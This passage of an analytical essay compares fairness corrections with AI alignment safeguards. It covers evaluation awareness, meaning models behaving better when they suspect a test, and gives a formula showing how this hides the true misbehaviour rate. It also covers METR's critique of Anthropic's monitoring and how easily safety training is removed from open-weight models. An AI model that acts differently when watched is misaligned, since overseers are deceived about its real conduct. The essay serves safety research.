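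A simple calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Let $a$ be the share of tests in which a model suspects it is being tested. If it misbehaves at rate $s$ when it suspects a test and at rate $u$ when it doesn't, the measured rate is

$$m = a\,s + (1-a)\,u.$$

Suppose the model suspects 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. The developer will measure a rate of 0.5%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there will be 5%, ten times as high. If $s$ and $u$ are equal, the model's suspicions make no difference. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of $m$ more precise.

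This undermines the most practical lesson from fairness research, which is to measure the result after each correction and again once the system is in use. AISI encountered the problem when it tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to models' internal activity. With that access, they can try to suppress a model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

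The problem most affects post-training that aims to make a model honest, because developers judge its success mainly by how the model behaves in tests. Højmark and colleagues found that one model became more responsive to its grader during training, which adds to the concern. The problem affects output filters less, because a filter is a separate system that developers can test on a fixed set of transcripts without involving the model. But a model could still write differently when it expects a filter to read its output.

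Filtering the pretraining text is easier to check. A model that lacks some knowledge may give the same answers as one that has it but doesn't reveal it, though further training can help tell them apart. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* regained the knowledge slowly. If they had still had it, it would probably have reappeared sooner, as it did in the models with circuit breaking.

An outside review of Anthropic's safety claims shows how little certainty current tests provide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, though it listed as a limitation that the models were aware of being tested unexpectedly often. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought this conclusion was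 probably right. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

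The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers' judgement gives developers little reason to prefer either training or monitoring. It also suggests that developers can't assume today's corrections will still be enough as models become more capable.

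### When anyone can download the model

Fairness researchers usually assume that the organisation using a correction wants it to work. A bank may apply its thresholds carelessly, but it has no reason to spend money defeating them. Someone who downloads a language model may want to defeat its safeguards. Output filters work only if that person chooses to run them, and further training can weaken the refusals that the developer added. Research that Großmann cites found that removing safety training from open-weight models was relatively easy compared with improving their biological abilities.

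Hsu and colleagues favoured post-processing partly because one central team can maintain it for many models. That advantage holds for a company that runs its models on its own servers, as Anthropic showed when it replaced its filters within weeks. Releasing the weights reverses this finding, because the developer loses control of the filter and the corrections that are hardest to change later become the most valuable.

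The closest parallel in fairness is the employment agency that repairs its records before sharing them, so that it doesn't have to trust each firm to correct its own model. Removing dangerous material from pretraining text follows the same reasoning, and *Deep Ignorance* provides good evidence for it. The case for correcting the data first is therefore stronger for open-weight models, at least for knowledge that a developer can identify and remove.

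The parallel also shows the weakness of the approach. The repair by Sohn and colleagues relied on firms to convert every new applicant's file. Similarly, a developer can clean the training text but not the documents that users later supply in a prompt.

Filtering also requires identifying the text that causes the harm. This is easier for weapons-related biology than for deception or the pursuit of power, which models might learn from ordinary novels and history books. Adding examples of good behavior may work better for those behaviors, but nobody has shown that the effect would last if someone deliberately trained the model to behave badly.

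### Different legal pressures

Discrimination law often focuses on the moment of decision, so using race to decide an application is generally riskier than using it only in training. Developers therefore have a legal reason to intervene early, separate from how well the correction works.

The same reason rarely applies to alignment. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon doesn't treat people differently based on a protected attribute, so it needs no special justification for acting on a model's outputs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists examples of possible safeguards without ranking them, including filtering the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and filtering inputs or outputs. The safeguards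 must be appropriate to the risk and robust against attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks and further training, and developers must consider how they will release the model.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could therefore make a good enough filter its main defence, but this would be hard to justify for a developer that releases the weights, because users can leave the filter out. Large developers tend to combine measures anyway. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training, safeguards that operate while the model is in use, and monitoring after launch.

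Discrimination law can still matter when a filter treats groups of users differently. Suppose a filter was trained mostly on standard English and mistakes harmless questions in African American English for threats. This alignment safeguard would have a fairness problem, and its developer could look for the cause with methods that fairness researchers already use. The developer could compare wrongful refusals between dialects, check whether the people who labelled the training examples made the same mistake, and correct the labels before retraining the filter. Setting a separate threshold for each dialect might be quicker, but the developer could then face the same objection as a bank that sets one for each race.
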